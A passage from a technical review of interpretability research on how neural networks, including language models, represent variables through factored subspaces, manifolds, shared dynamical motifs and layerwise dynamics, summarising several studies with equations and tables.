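*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such interactions by generating data from "agents" that respond to each other. Each agent is a small random process whose output depends on its hidden state and on the input it receives. In the simplest case, two agents each receive the other's output as input.

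Suppose the first agent has R states, and the second has S states and X possible outputs. The representation has to include the second agent's latest output as well as its state, because the first agent hasn't responded to it yet. The joint and factored dimensions are then

D<sub>joint</sub> = R × S × X − 1

D<sub>factored</sub> = R + S × X − 2

With three of each, the numbers are 26 and 10. The factored representation loses no information even though the agents constantly influence each other, because the sequence contains everything they send to each other.

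In one experiment, up to five agents played a version of the game of telephone, with each agent's output going to the next agent in a circle. Each agent needs eight dimensions of its own:

| Agents | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions | Joint dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 728 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 | 6,560 | 32 | 52 |
| 5 | 59,048 | 40 | 124 |

The last column is the fair comparison for measurements that use the 95% threshold. In that comparison, the trained transformers were within one dimension of the factored prediction, while the joint representation would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many dimensions as the factored one.

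Ehrlich and colleagues also checked whether a transformer uses these subspaces to make its predictions. In a model trained on two agents, they replaced the contents of one agent's subspace with what the model would have stored after a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and the correct predictions if only that agent's history had been different. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

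Hiding one agent's outputs changed the result. The data then contained less, but predicting it took more dimensions. The best possible predictor needed 8 dimensions with both agents visible and about 22 with either one hidden, because it had to account for what the hidden agent might have done and how that would have affected the visible one. The trained transformers went from an average of 16 dimensions to 27, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

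Variables can interact heavily without their dimensions multiplying, provided that the text shows how they affect each other. Ordinary text often doesn't show this. For example, a novel may report what two characters say but leave the reader to guess what each has concluded about the other. Language probably has many hidden interactions like this, and the experiments suggest that these are the ones that require extra dimensions.

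Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any sequence made up of two streams can be described as two agents responding to each other. However, the theorem doesn't limit the size of the agents. One agent could be as complicated as the whole sequence, in which case the factored description would save very little.

### From toy models to language models

Shai and colleagues partly replicated the result in recurrent networks, which also separated the variables, but less cleanly than transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, matching the factored prediction. With 64 units, it needed about 16, and LSTMs spread their activity over more dimensions even with 32 units. A linear readout could still recover all five processes in every model. Even a recurrent network with 256 units, enough for the full joint representation, ended up much closer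 to the factored one.

Shai and colleagues expect the pressure to separate variables to be extreme in frontier models, and arithmetic partly supports this. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers, like that of Llama 3.1 8B, has room for a joint representation of only seven three-state variables, because eight would need 6,560 dimensions. A factored representation would have room for 2,048. A language model therefore can't jointly represent everything it tracks, but this doesn't show that it keeps all its variables separate. It could still combine small groups of variables, ignore some of the connections between them, or make unrelated variables share directions.

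All of these experiments used small models and artificial data. For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the correct predictive vectors, so there is no target to compare a model's activity with. Both teams say researchers still need ways to find the separate subspaces when the factors are unknown.

Counts based on variance can also miss small but important directions, as with "not" in the sentiment networks, and a transformer might use such directions to store the connections between variables. Ehrlich and colleagues add that these counts can't detect features that share directions. So a count of 11 dimensions is good evidence that the model stores the five processes separately, but weaker evidence that it stores nothing else.

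### Reusing the same dynamics for different tasks

Keeping variables separate helps shorten the description of a single task. But a language model performs many tasks, and its dynamical description would still become very long if each task had its own dynamics.

Neuroscientists have studied this in recurrent networks trained on many short laboratory-style tasks at once. In networks trained on 20 tasks, groups of units specialise in processes that several tasks share, such as responding in the direction opposite to a cue. Silencing a group mainly harms performance on the tasks that rely on it. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) investigated the dynamics behind this specialisation in networks trained on 15 tasks.

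In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits, and then has to respond in the same direction, or in the opposite direction in the MemoryAnti task. A separate rule input indicates which task to do. The network stores the direction in a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points with one position for each direction. During the wait, the ring lies in dimensions that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that do.

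Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same ring by changing the rule input from one task's to the other's in small steps and following the fixed points. They counted the points as shared if the points moved smoothly and kept their stability. A sudden jump or a change in stability suggested that the tasks used different dynamics. By this test, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share a ring. The two tasks differ earlier, when the same cue sends the state towards opposite sides of the ring.

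Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces dynamical motifs. Two other tasks, which require sorting directions into two categories, share a pair of attractors that store the category. They also share unstable fixed points that act as a decision boundary, pushing the state towards one category or the other. A shortage of units doesn't seem to cause this sharing, because much larger networks without noise also shared motifs. Some tasks did need their own dynamics, including two that required judging whether a second stimulus matched the first.

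The motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for MemoryAnti. They then froze the network, including its 65,536 recurrent weights, and trained only the 256 numbers of the new rule input. The network learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as one that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without the "anti" motif learned it much more slowly or failed.

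A short dynamical description would need this kind of reuse. Once someone has described the "anti" motif and the ring, they can describe MemoryAnti in one more sentence, whereas a task that requires a new motif needs a much longer description.

### How many motifs for how many tasks?

The most useful evidence would be a curve showing how the number of motifs grows as a network learns more tasks. Short descriptions would look much more feasible if 150 tasks needed only a few more motifs than 15. If the number of motifs grew as fast as the number of tasks, a list of motifs would become nearly as long as a list of tasks. Driscoll and colleagues used one set of 15 tasks, so their experiments provide at most one point on this curve.

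Even that point is hard to determine. The step-by-step comparison works on pairs of tasks, and 15 tasks make 105 pairs. If the fixed points jump along one path between two rule inputs, another path might still connect them smoothly. Networks can also contain hundreds of fixed points that play no part in the current task. Counting specialised groups of units is easier but isn't a reliable substitute. In the work on 20 tasks, the main network had about 15 groups, but the number ranged from 2 to 30 across networks with different settings, mainly because their units responded to input differently.

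The choice of tasks also matters. The 15 tasks combined a smaller number of ingredients, such as remembering, categorising and reversing a direction, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this is why the networks developed reusable motifs. Language also has reusable ingredients, but nobody knows how many. The tasks' inputs were also much steadier than text, staying constant, apart from noise, for whole stretches of a trial. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that fixed points may not be enough to explain tasks whose input changes continuously, as it does when a network processes text.

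In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026) trained a recurrent network to control a simulated arm. Ten learned add-ons, called adapters, could each modify the network's dynamics, five for the outward half of a movement and five for the return. Five movements used all five outward adapters but only two return adapters, so ten half-movements needed seven adapters. The training setup probably influenced this result, because one objective rewarded the network for identifying the movement from its outward half. Recombining the adapters also let the network produce a new movement with about a seventh of the error of a standard multitask network.

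*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar mixture of sharing and separation in 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, though choosing among three options needed one more dimension than choosing between two. The fifth task, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used a nearly separate subspace. Brains also seem to share subspaces across tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that monkeys used the same neural subspaces for information that mattered in more than one of three related tasks.

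Ordinary training doesn't always produce compact parts. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five arithmetic rules and identified the weights that mattered most for each rule. In networks trained without a penalty on using many weights, these sets of weights were large and diffuse, and each set performed its rule imperfectly on its own. With a strong penalty, the sets were much smaller, and each performed its rule almost as well as the whole network.

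This doesn't necessarily conflict with the transformers that separated their variables without any such penalty, because separate patterns of activity can involve the same units and weights. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks where those motifs didn't correspond to distinct groups of units. Separate patterns of activity may be enough for a dynamical description, but someone listing circuits would still have to sort out the connections those patterns share.

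A network with reusable parts may still need more training to handle new combinations of them. In *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) built tasks from sequences of three operations, drawn from a set of six. An ordinary recurrent network with task labels learned its training tasks but did badly on new sequences until it was trained further. A system with built-in modules could work out a new sequence from one example. Driscoll and colleagues' networks also needed some training to learn a new task, even when they already had all the motifs.

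Better tools could make it easier to measure how much networks share. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared three automatic measures of similarity between networks. Only the one designed for dynamics gave the expected results as networks learned the parts of a combined task. When the researchers applied it to Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent model, the recurrent dynamics seemed to change little as the model learned simple tasks. They suspect that Mamba's dynamics are already rich enough for such tasks. If so, the motifs found in older networks may not carry over directly.

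*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) presents a method for detecting sudden changes in a network's dynamics during training. In a network trained on 15 tasks, the method's signal coincided with changes in the dynamics for one task, MemoryPro. The method could help researchers find when motifs form, but they would still need to analyse tasks one by one to show that several share a motif.

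### Fractured and entangled representations

Correct behaviour doesn't guarantee that a network has any clean parts to find. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues made this case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

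The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images but had very different internal structures. In the bred network for the skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't match any recognisable part of the skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call such representations fractured, because the network handles one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled, because the same parts of the network affect unrelated things. They suspect that large models have the same problem.

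This seriously challenges the idea that gradient descent naturally learns cleanly separated parts, but it doesn't contradict the transformer experiments. When a network is trained on one picture, it gets no examples of the mouth moving independently of the rest of the skull, so training doesn't reward a separate control for the mouth. In the transformer experiments, the five hidden processes vary independently across a huge number of sequences, so training rewards keeping them separate. Ordinary text probably contains both situations. Tense and sentiment appear in almost every combination, while many rarer variables appear in only a few.

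A language model could therefore keep its common variables separate but have fractured representations of the rare ones. This would lengthen a dynamical description even if every task followed simple rules, because a researcher would have to describe the same rule once for each place the network had learned it.

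## How much do manifolds shorten the account of a real language model?

Gurnee and colleagues' study of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the most complete geometric account of a behaviour in a language model in everyday use. It is a useful test because line-breaking depends on several variables at once. The researchers also described the behaviour first in terms of features and then in terms of curves, so one can compare the lengths of the two accounts.

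### Counting characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word wouldn't fit on the current one. The model receives only tokens, which come without character counts, so it has to work out the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word.

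Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters per line and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

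An attribution graph for this prompt showed the main steps. Features for the character count and the line width feed into features for the distance from the end of the line. These combine with features for the planned word, "aluminum", to raise the probability of a newline.

The researchers then measured how each feature's activity changes with the character count. Ten features cover the counts from 1 to 150. Each responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts increase. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls within the overlap.

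This pattern suggested that the features marked points along a curve. To check, the researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each of the 150 counts. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages, and in those six dimensions the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features.

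A curve that twists through six dimensions can represent counts from 1 to 150 with vectors of about the same length, while keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, keeping 41 distinct from 42 would require the vector for 150 to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors, which makes length a poor way to store information. Giving each count its own direction would avoid these problems but take 150 dimensions.

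Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace. When they deleted it at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, and deleting it had little effect elsewhere. They also changed the count that the model perceived in the "aluminum" prompt by replacing each activation a with

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the average activation for a count of c. They did this at three early layers for the last two tokens, adjusting the count for the earlier token to match. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the curve is part of how the model decides, and not just a place where researchers can read off the count.

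### Comparing one curve with another

The line width has a similar curve, which the model stores at the newline tokens. To detect when a line is nearly full, the model has to compare a position on this curve with a position on the curve for the character count.

Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, make the comparison. An attention head multiplies a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens with the largest products. In boundary heads, the weights that produce these vectors rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The product is therefore largest when the line is almost full, whatever its width, and the head then attends strongly to the previous newline.

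One boundary head gives only a rough estimate of the characters remaining. The first head, for example, produces similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. That sum lies on another curve, mostly in two dimensions.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so adding the two vectors keeps the two quantities distinct. If characters remaining are plotted against word length, a straight line separates the combinations that require a new line from those that don't, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to make the decision. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real data, it ranked a place where a newline belonged above one where it didn't about 91% of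 the time. Some of the errors came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues found the computation of the character count to be the most complicated mechanism in their study. Several heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head works best over a different stretch of the line. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97%. The geometry describes the heads' combined output, but a full account still has to list the heads and explain what each one contributes.

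### What the "complexity tax" amounts to

Gurnee and colleagues consider features and manifolds to be dual descriptions of the same object. A researcher can describe the character count as the activity of ten features or as a position on a curve, and a boundary head as a table of connections between features or as a rotation. Both descriptions can be correct, and the complexity tax is the extra complexity that remains when a researcher stops at the more fragmented one.

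For the character count alone, the manifold shortens the account only modestly. One curve replaces ten features, whereas the earlier example of three counts assumed a separate feature for each of 150 values. The reduction is even smaller if one writes out the numbers, because the ten features require ten directions in the residual stream and the curve requires six, plus a specification of its shape. The manifold mostly helps by making the explanation easier for a person to state and remember.

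The saving is larger when variables interact. If the line width also had ten features, connecting them to the ten count features would take 100 weights for each boundary head, or 300 for three heads. The geometric account needs one rotation per head, each with a different offset. The gap widens with more features per variable.

In Haiku, though, the main steps combine only two quantities at a time. A single table for 150 counts, 150 widths and 15 word lengths would have 337,500 entries. The model instead combines the count with the width to get the characters remaining, which would take a table of 22,500 entries. It then compares the characters remaining with the word length, which would take another 600 entries if covering the first 40 values of characters remaining is enough. Working in steps removes most of the combinatorial growth, and the attribution graph shows those steps as clearly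 as the curves do. The geometry then shortens the description of each step.

Some evidence also suggests that the variables are not completely separate. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45. One is active at all line widths, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. If many count features divided up like this, the list would start to grow with the number of combinations of variables. They found the curve by averaging over all widths, which would hide such a dependence.

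### What the geometric account leaves to features

The researchers first tried to understand line-breaking without features, and struggled. They didn't know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at newlines, and they were looking for straight lines instead of curves. They learned what to look for from the features. Even then, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about newlines until the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. So the geometric account is shorter to read, but producing it also required most of the work of a feature account.

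The account also covers only part of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues described the semantic steps, such as how the model settles on "aluminum" as the next word, only in terms of features. They did not study how the model estimates line width from several uneven lines, responds when the width changes, or handles words made of several tokens. They chose line-breaking partly because models do it well and examples with known answers are easy to generate. Choosing a next word in general is much harder to study this way.

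One experiment shows how a short account can miss exceptions. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, where a count may need to start somewhere other than a newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt disrupted the prediction of a newline. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, including ">>" and "}}", had a large one, and most of those were related to code or served as separators.

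The curves don't show which strings will do this. Predicting it requires knowing what the same heads do in other kinds of text, the sort of detail Hendrycks and Hiscott expected short explanations to leave out. Still, the researchers found the exception because they already knew which heads to examine.

### Other quantities with a natural order

Line-breaking involves unusually well-behaved variables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for five other quantities, studying each one separately, in three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the model's activations for each value of a quantity, then counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the value from the activations.

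| Quantity | Directions needed | Probe score on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number, by powers of ten | 4–5 | 54–69% of variation explained |

Bracket depth looks like the closest match for the character count, but its single direction may mostly distinguish being inside brackets from being outside them. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 features that varied most with depth responded selectively to particular depths. However, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, while depth 0 was far from the rest. The probes' results also support this interpretation, since they were at least 99% accurate on their training examples but only a little over 50% accurate on new ones. The result for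 table columns is more convincing.

The manifold account clearly fails for the size of a number. The averages did not progress in order from small numbers to large ones, and individual features activated erratically. None of the top 20 features rose or fell steadily with size. That alone would not rule out a curve, since features that tile a curve can rise and then fall, but these features showed no orderly tiling either. A probe could still recover a good deal of information about size, so a model can encode an ordered quantity without arranging it in a way that shortens the description.

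Bassi and Tomar suggest that neat curves appear when a model can read the quantity from the token itself, and that quantities which depend on other positions or on meaning give messier results. This fits the failure for number size, but not the results for bracket depth or Haiku's character count. Both of these quantities depend on the earlier text, since a bracket can open at any depth and a character count includes the characters that came before.

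All three models encoded indentation about equally well, but some attention heads in Qwen rearranged the geometry of that encoding much more than any in the Gemma models did. A researcher may therefore need a new geometric account for each model, even for the same quantity.

To test the directions they had found, Bassi and Tomar took the three most important ones for each quantity and swapped their contents with those from a token with a different value of that quantity. For table columns in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 92% to 18%, while swapping random directions made almost no difference. This shows that the information is concentrated in a few directions, but not that the model uses them, because the researchers didn't measure whether the swaps changed the model's output.

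### How common is multidimensional structure?

Testing quantities that researchers already have in mind can't show how much of a model consists of curves and surfaces. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, searched for such shapes without choosing the quantities in advance. Their method learns units that, unlike ordinary features, can combine several directions:

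z = λ<sub>1</sub>(v<sub>1</sub> · x)² + λ<sub>2</sub>(v<sub>2</sub> · x)² + …

Here x is the model's activation, z is the unit's activity, each v is a direction, and each λ is a positive or negative weight. A unit needs two directions to represent a circle and three to represent a sphere, so the number of directions with substantial weights indicates how many dimensions the shape takes up.

Dooms and colleagues applied this to a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. In every layer they tested, units that could combine a few directions reproduced the model's activations more accurately than units limited to one direction. In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to capture most of these units well. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes.

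These results suggest that multidimensional structure is common, but they don't give a reliable figure for how common. The method limited each unit to a small number of directions. Without that limit, most units spread over nearly all the available dimensions, so the low dimensionality comes partly from the method. The individual units were also unstable. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they penalised activity shared 15–50% of their units, although those with similar penalties shared more than 90% of the overall subspace.

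Some units with several dimensions contained separate clusters rather than a smooth curve. One unit for references to the United States, for example, had a small cluster for each token in "U.S.". Others showed a smooth progression, such as one in which the French "de" in names ranged from uses that resemble the English "of" to unrelated uses. A smooth progression can have a short description, but a description of separate clusters still has to list them.

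The researchers examined these units one by one and did not intervene on them, so their results provide little evidence about how variables interact or whether the model uses the shapes in its computation.

### Curves that feature lists break up

Part of the complexity tax may come from the tools that produce lists of features. A sparse autoencoder, one of the most common, learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up features, with only a few active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability research company Goodfire, examines how sparse autoencoders handle curves.

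In the best case, the autoencoder captures the curve compactly. If the curve spans three dimensions, the same three features can reconstruct every point on it. The autoencoder can also shatter the curve by giving each stretch its own feature. Dilution falls between these extremes, with many overlapping features sharing the curve and no small group covering it.

All three happened with artificial data made by adding together a few known shapes at a time, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoder shattered the shapes when it could use too few features at once and diluted them when it could use too many.

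Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for concepts such as temperature, years and days of the week. The autoencoders showed dilution, on average needing far more features to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

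Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The sparse autoencoder spread this curve over 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and names for the parties in a court case, and none mentioned rhyme. A single phrase about rhyming with "-ore" explains what the 23 features have in common. But the features probably also matter in texts where rhyme is irrelevant, so a full description of the model can't replace them with the curve.

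Bhalla and colleagues also developed a way to find such groups without knowing the variable in advance, which would address one of the main difficulties in the line-breaking study. They used an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, to estimate how strongly each pair of features is linked:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> J<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub> s<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>)

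In this formula, s<sub>i</sub> is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and h<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often it is active overall. A positive J<sub>ij</sub> means features i and j tend to be active together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Both can indicate a shared curve, because features for different stretches of a shattered curve are rarely active at the same time.

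Groups of strongly linked features recovered the known structures for temperature and colour, and revealed one the researchers hadn't known about, for how uncertain scientific measurements are. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to mixtures of things make the groups unreliable.

The tests on Llama covered one concept at a time. The artificial data combined several shapes, but only by adding them, so the shapes didn't interact. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* acknowledges that finding manifolds is only half the task, because researchers also have to explain the computations that use them.

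### Steering along a curve

If a curve describes a variable well, moving along the curve should change the model's output in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

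The model's output probabilities form a curve too. When the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to nearby days, such as Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days form a ring. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters of the alphabet and for ages.

The usual way to steer a model is to move its activation in a straight line from a starting point h<sub>0</sub> to a target h<sub>1</sub>:

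h(t) = (1 − t)h<sub>0</sub> + t h<sub>1</sub>

where t goes from 0 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the position along the curve from u<sub>0</sub> to u<sub>1</sub> and used a function s to turn each position back into an activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u<sub>0</sub> + t u<sub>1</sub>)

Going from Monday to Thursday along the curve made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, the probability often jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and sometimes much of it went to unrelated words. The researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces:

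| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. The researchers also chose an orderly sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the original curve more closely than a straight line did, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks. This is better evidence than a plot of averages because it shows that positions on the curve predict what the model does.

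Each of these tasks has a single variable, the answer. Working out "four days after Monday" requires combining a day with a number, but the curve at layer 28 describes only the result, not how the model did the addition.

Another experiment had two variables, the row and column of a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving across the sheet in one direction changed only the row, and moving in the other changed only the column. Two coordinates could therefore replace a list of 25 positions. This clearly shows separate control in a real language model, but the row and column hardly depend on each other, so it is a much easier case than variables that interact.

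### Could the curves come from one-dimensional features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that one-dimensional features are the basic units. They suppose that a model represents a text x as

f(x) = z<sub>1</sub>(x)a<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>(x)a<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>M</sub>(x)a<sub>M</sub>

Each a is a fixed direction for one "atomic" feature, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for all but a few features. On this view, curves appear because the strengths are correlated. For example, a date near the end of January might activate a feature for January strongly and one for February weakly, so it would lie between the two months.

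They tested this on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. From a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, they picked twelve related to months and recorded their strengths on all 366 dates of a leap year. These strengths alone, without the features' directions, reproduced the curved arrangement of dates found in the full vectors. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. A curved plot is therefore not enough to show that the model treats the curve as a single unit.

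Peng and colleagues also argue that lists of features are more stable than critics think. Their theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In autoencoders with 4,096 features, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072. Features that seemed to split sometimes came back. A feature for words beginning with "a" was replaced by narrower ones for "ab", "ap" and "as" at medium sizes, then reappeared at the largest. The list still gets longer as the autoencoder grows, but many of the added features may describe new things rather than divide old ones more finely.

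The evidence on curves is limited. The researchers chose the features by inspection, studied dates and colours separately, and did not intervene on either. They also used embedding models, and they suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory.

For a single variable, the disagreement hardly changes the length of the description. "Twelve month features, with neighbouring months overlapping" is nearly as short as "a ring of dates". The atomic view might also explain why steering in a straight line fails, since moving directly from Monday to Thursday could turn the Monday feature down and the Thursday feature up without activating the features for the days between. Peng and colleagues did not test this.

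The choice between describing a model with individual features and with manifolds matters more when variables interact. A boundary head in Haiku rotates a whole curve at once, and a table of connections between individual features would obscure that rotation. The atomic theory covers what a model's vectors contain but not how its layers transform them, so even if it is right about the features, researchers who rely on it could end up with needlessly long descriptions of the computation.

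## What do dynamical accounts of whole language models leave out?

The curves for character counts and weekdays each describe a single variable. Some researchers instead treat the whole model as a dynamical system, whatever its text is about, and their descriptions can fit on a few lines. How much such a description explains depends on whether it predicts the next token the model will produce or only how the model's state usually moves before producing it.

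### The path that all texts share

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* follows the residual stream through a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 24 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and, for each piece, recorded the last token's vector after every layer. The resulting trajectories clustered tightly around a common path.

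To find out how many dimensions the bundle needs, they kept only its leading directions after each layer and measured how much the model's final probabilities changed. With 256 directions, the change was about a tenth of the difference between predictions for unrelated texts. These directions make up a quarter of the available dimensions, but are still far too many to interpret one by one. They also rotate from layer to layer.

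The researchers then approximated the motion with one equation:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)<sup>T</sup> x(t) + w(t,τ)

Here x(t) is the vector after layer t. The matrix R(t)<sup>T</sup> re-expresses this vector in terms of the bundle's directions at that layer, Λ stretches or shrinks it along each direction, and R(t+τ) turns the result to match the bundle's directions τ layers later. The last term, w, is random noise whose variance grows by about 20% per layer. The predicted positions look similar to the real ones as a group. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart was correct 46–61% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

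The equation has about 12.6 million free parameters, many more than its short form suggests. The noise has only two, but each of the 24 rotations R is in 1,024 dimensions and has about 524,000. The model itself has far more parameters than the equation, and similar equations fit several newer models, apart from some deviations in the first and last layers.

A bigger problem is that the noise term replaces everything about a particular text that the average motion doesn't capture. This variation isn't random, since the same text always produces the same trajectory through the model's layers. The researchers suggest that the variation contains the meaning. They did not use the equation to predict tokens. They imagine a future model in which a few equations describe the shared motion and a neural network models the rest, but someone would still have to explain that network.

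Random strings of tokens also followed a similar path, although a classifier could separate them from real text. Much of the shared path therefore seems to reflect how the model processes any input.

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether Llama 3.1 8B returns to its usual path after a disturbance. They reduced the residual stream to the two directions with the most variance, moved the state to different points in that plane, and watched where the next layers took it. After a disturbance at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its normal path. After one at the first or last layer, it often ended up far away. (Their summary places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but recovery was best from the middle ones.)

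This is limited evidence of stability. To place the state at a chosen point in the plane, they set the other 4,094 directions to their average values, which removed whatever the text had contributed there. The state's return to its usual path within the plane doesn't show that the model recovered that information, and they didn't check which tokens the model went on to predict. Although they favour the dynamical approach, they also caution that the low dimension may reflect how easy it is to process ordinary Wikipedia text, and that harder tasks might reveal richer dynamics.

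Theories of attention have similar omissions. One simplified model, which ignores the learned attention weights and the MLPs, treats tokens as points on a sphere that attract one another and gather into clusters as they pass through the layers. Farid measured how closely the tokens' vectors point in the same direction in GPT-2, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, this similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The omissions make the theory a better description of GPT-2 before training than after.

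### If every concept has its own attractor

We learn little about a particular text from a path that all texts share. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose a more detailed account, in which a model's layers draw texts about the same concept towards the same region. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about four fictional worlds, including Middle-earth and Narnia. The questions shared almost no keywords, but by layer 24 their vectors had formed a separate cluster for each world. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

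In practice, Chytas and Singh usually calculate an attractor by averaging the vectors of a concept's examples at one layer. Adding the average for Java while the model was processing Python code made it rewrite the code in Java, with no instruction to do so. Subtracting the average for toxic text reduced the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B's output from 71.6 to 37.7.

An average like this indicates what kind of text the model will produce, but not which words. For example, a vector for Java can't determine whether the next line starts a loop or returns a value. Chytas and Singh say that even the full distribution of states within an attractor doesn't directly define the next-token probabilities, because those probabilities depend on the particular input.

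It is also unclear what the word "attractor" adds here. Vectors for texts on the same topic could cluster simply because they contain the same features. To support the dynamical interpretation, Chytas and Singh approximate the model's layers by repeating one simple map:

φ(v) = Mv + b

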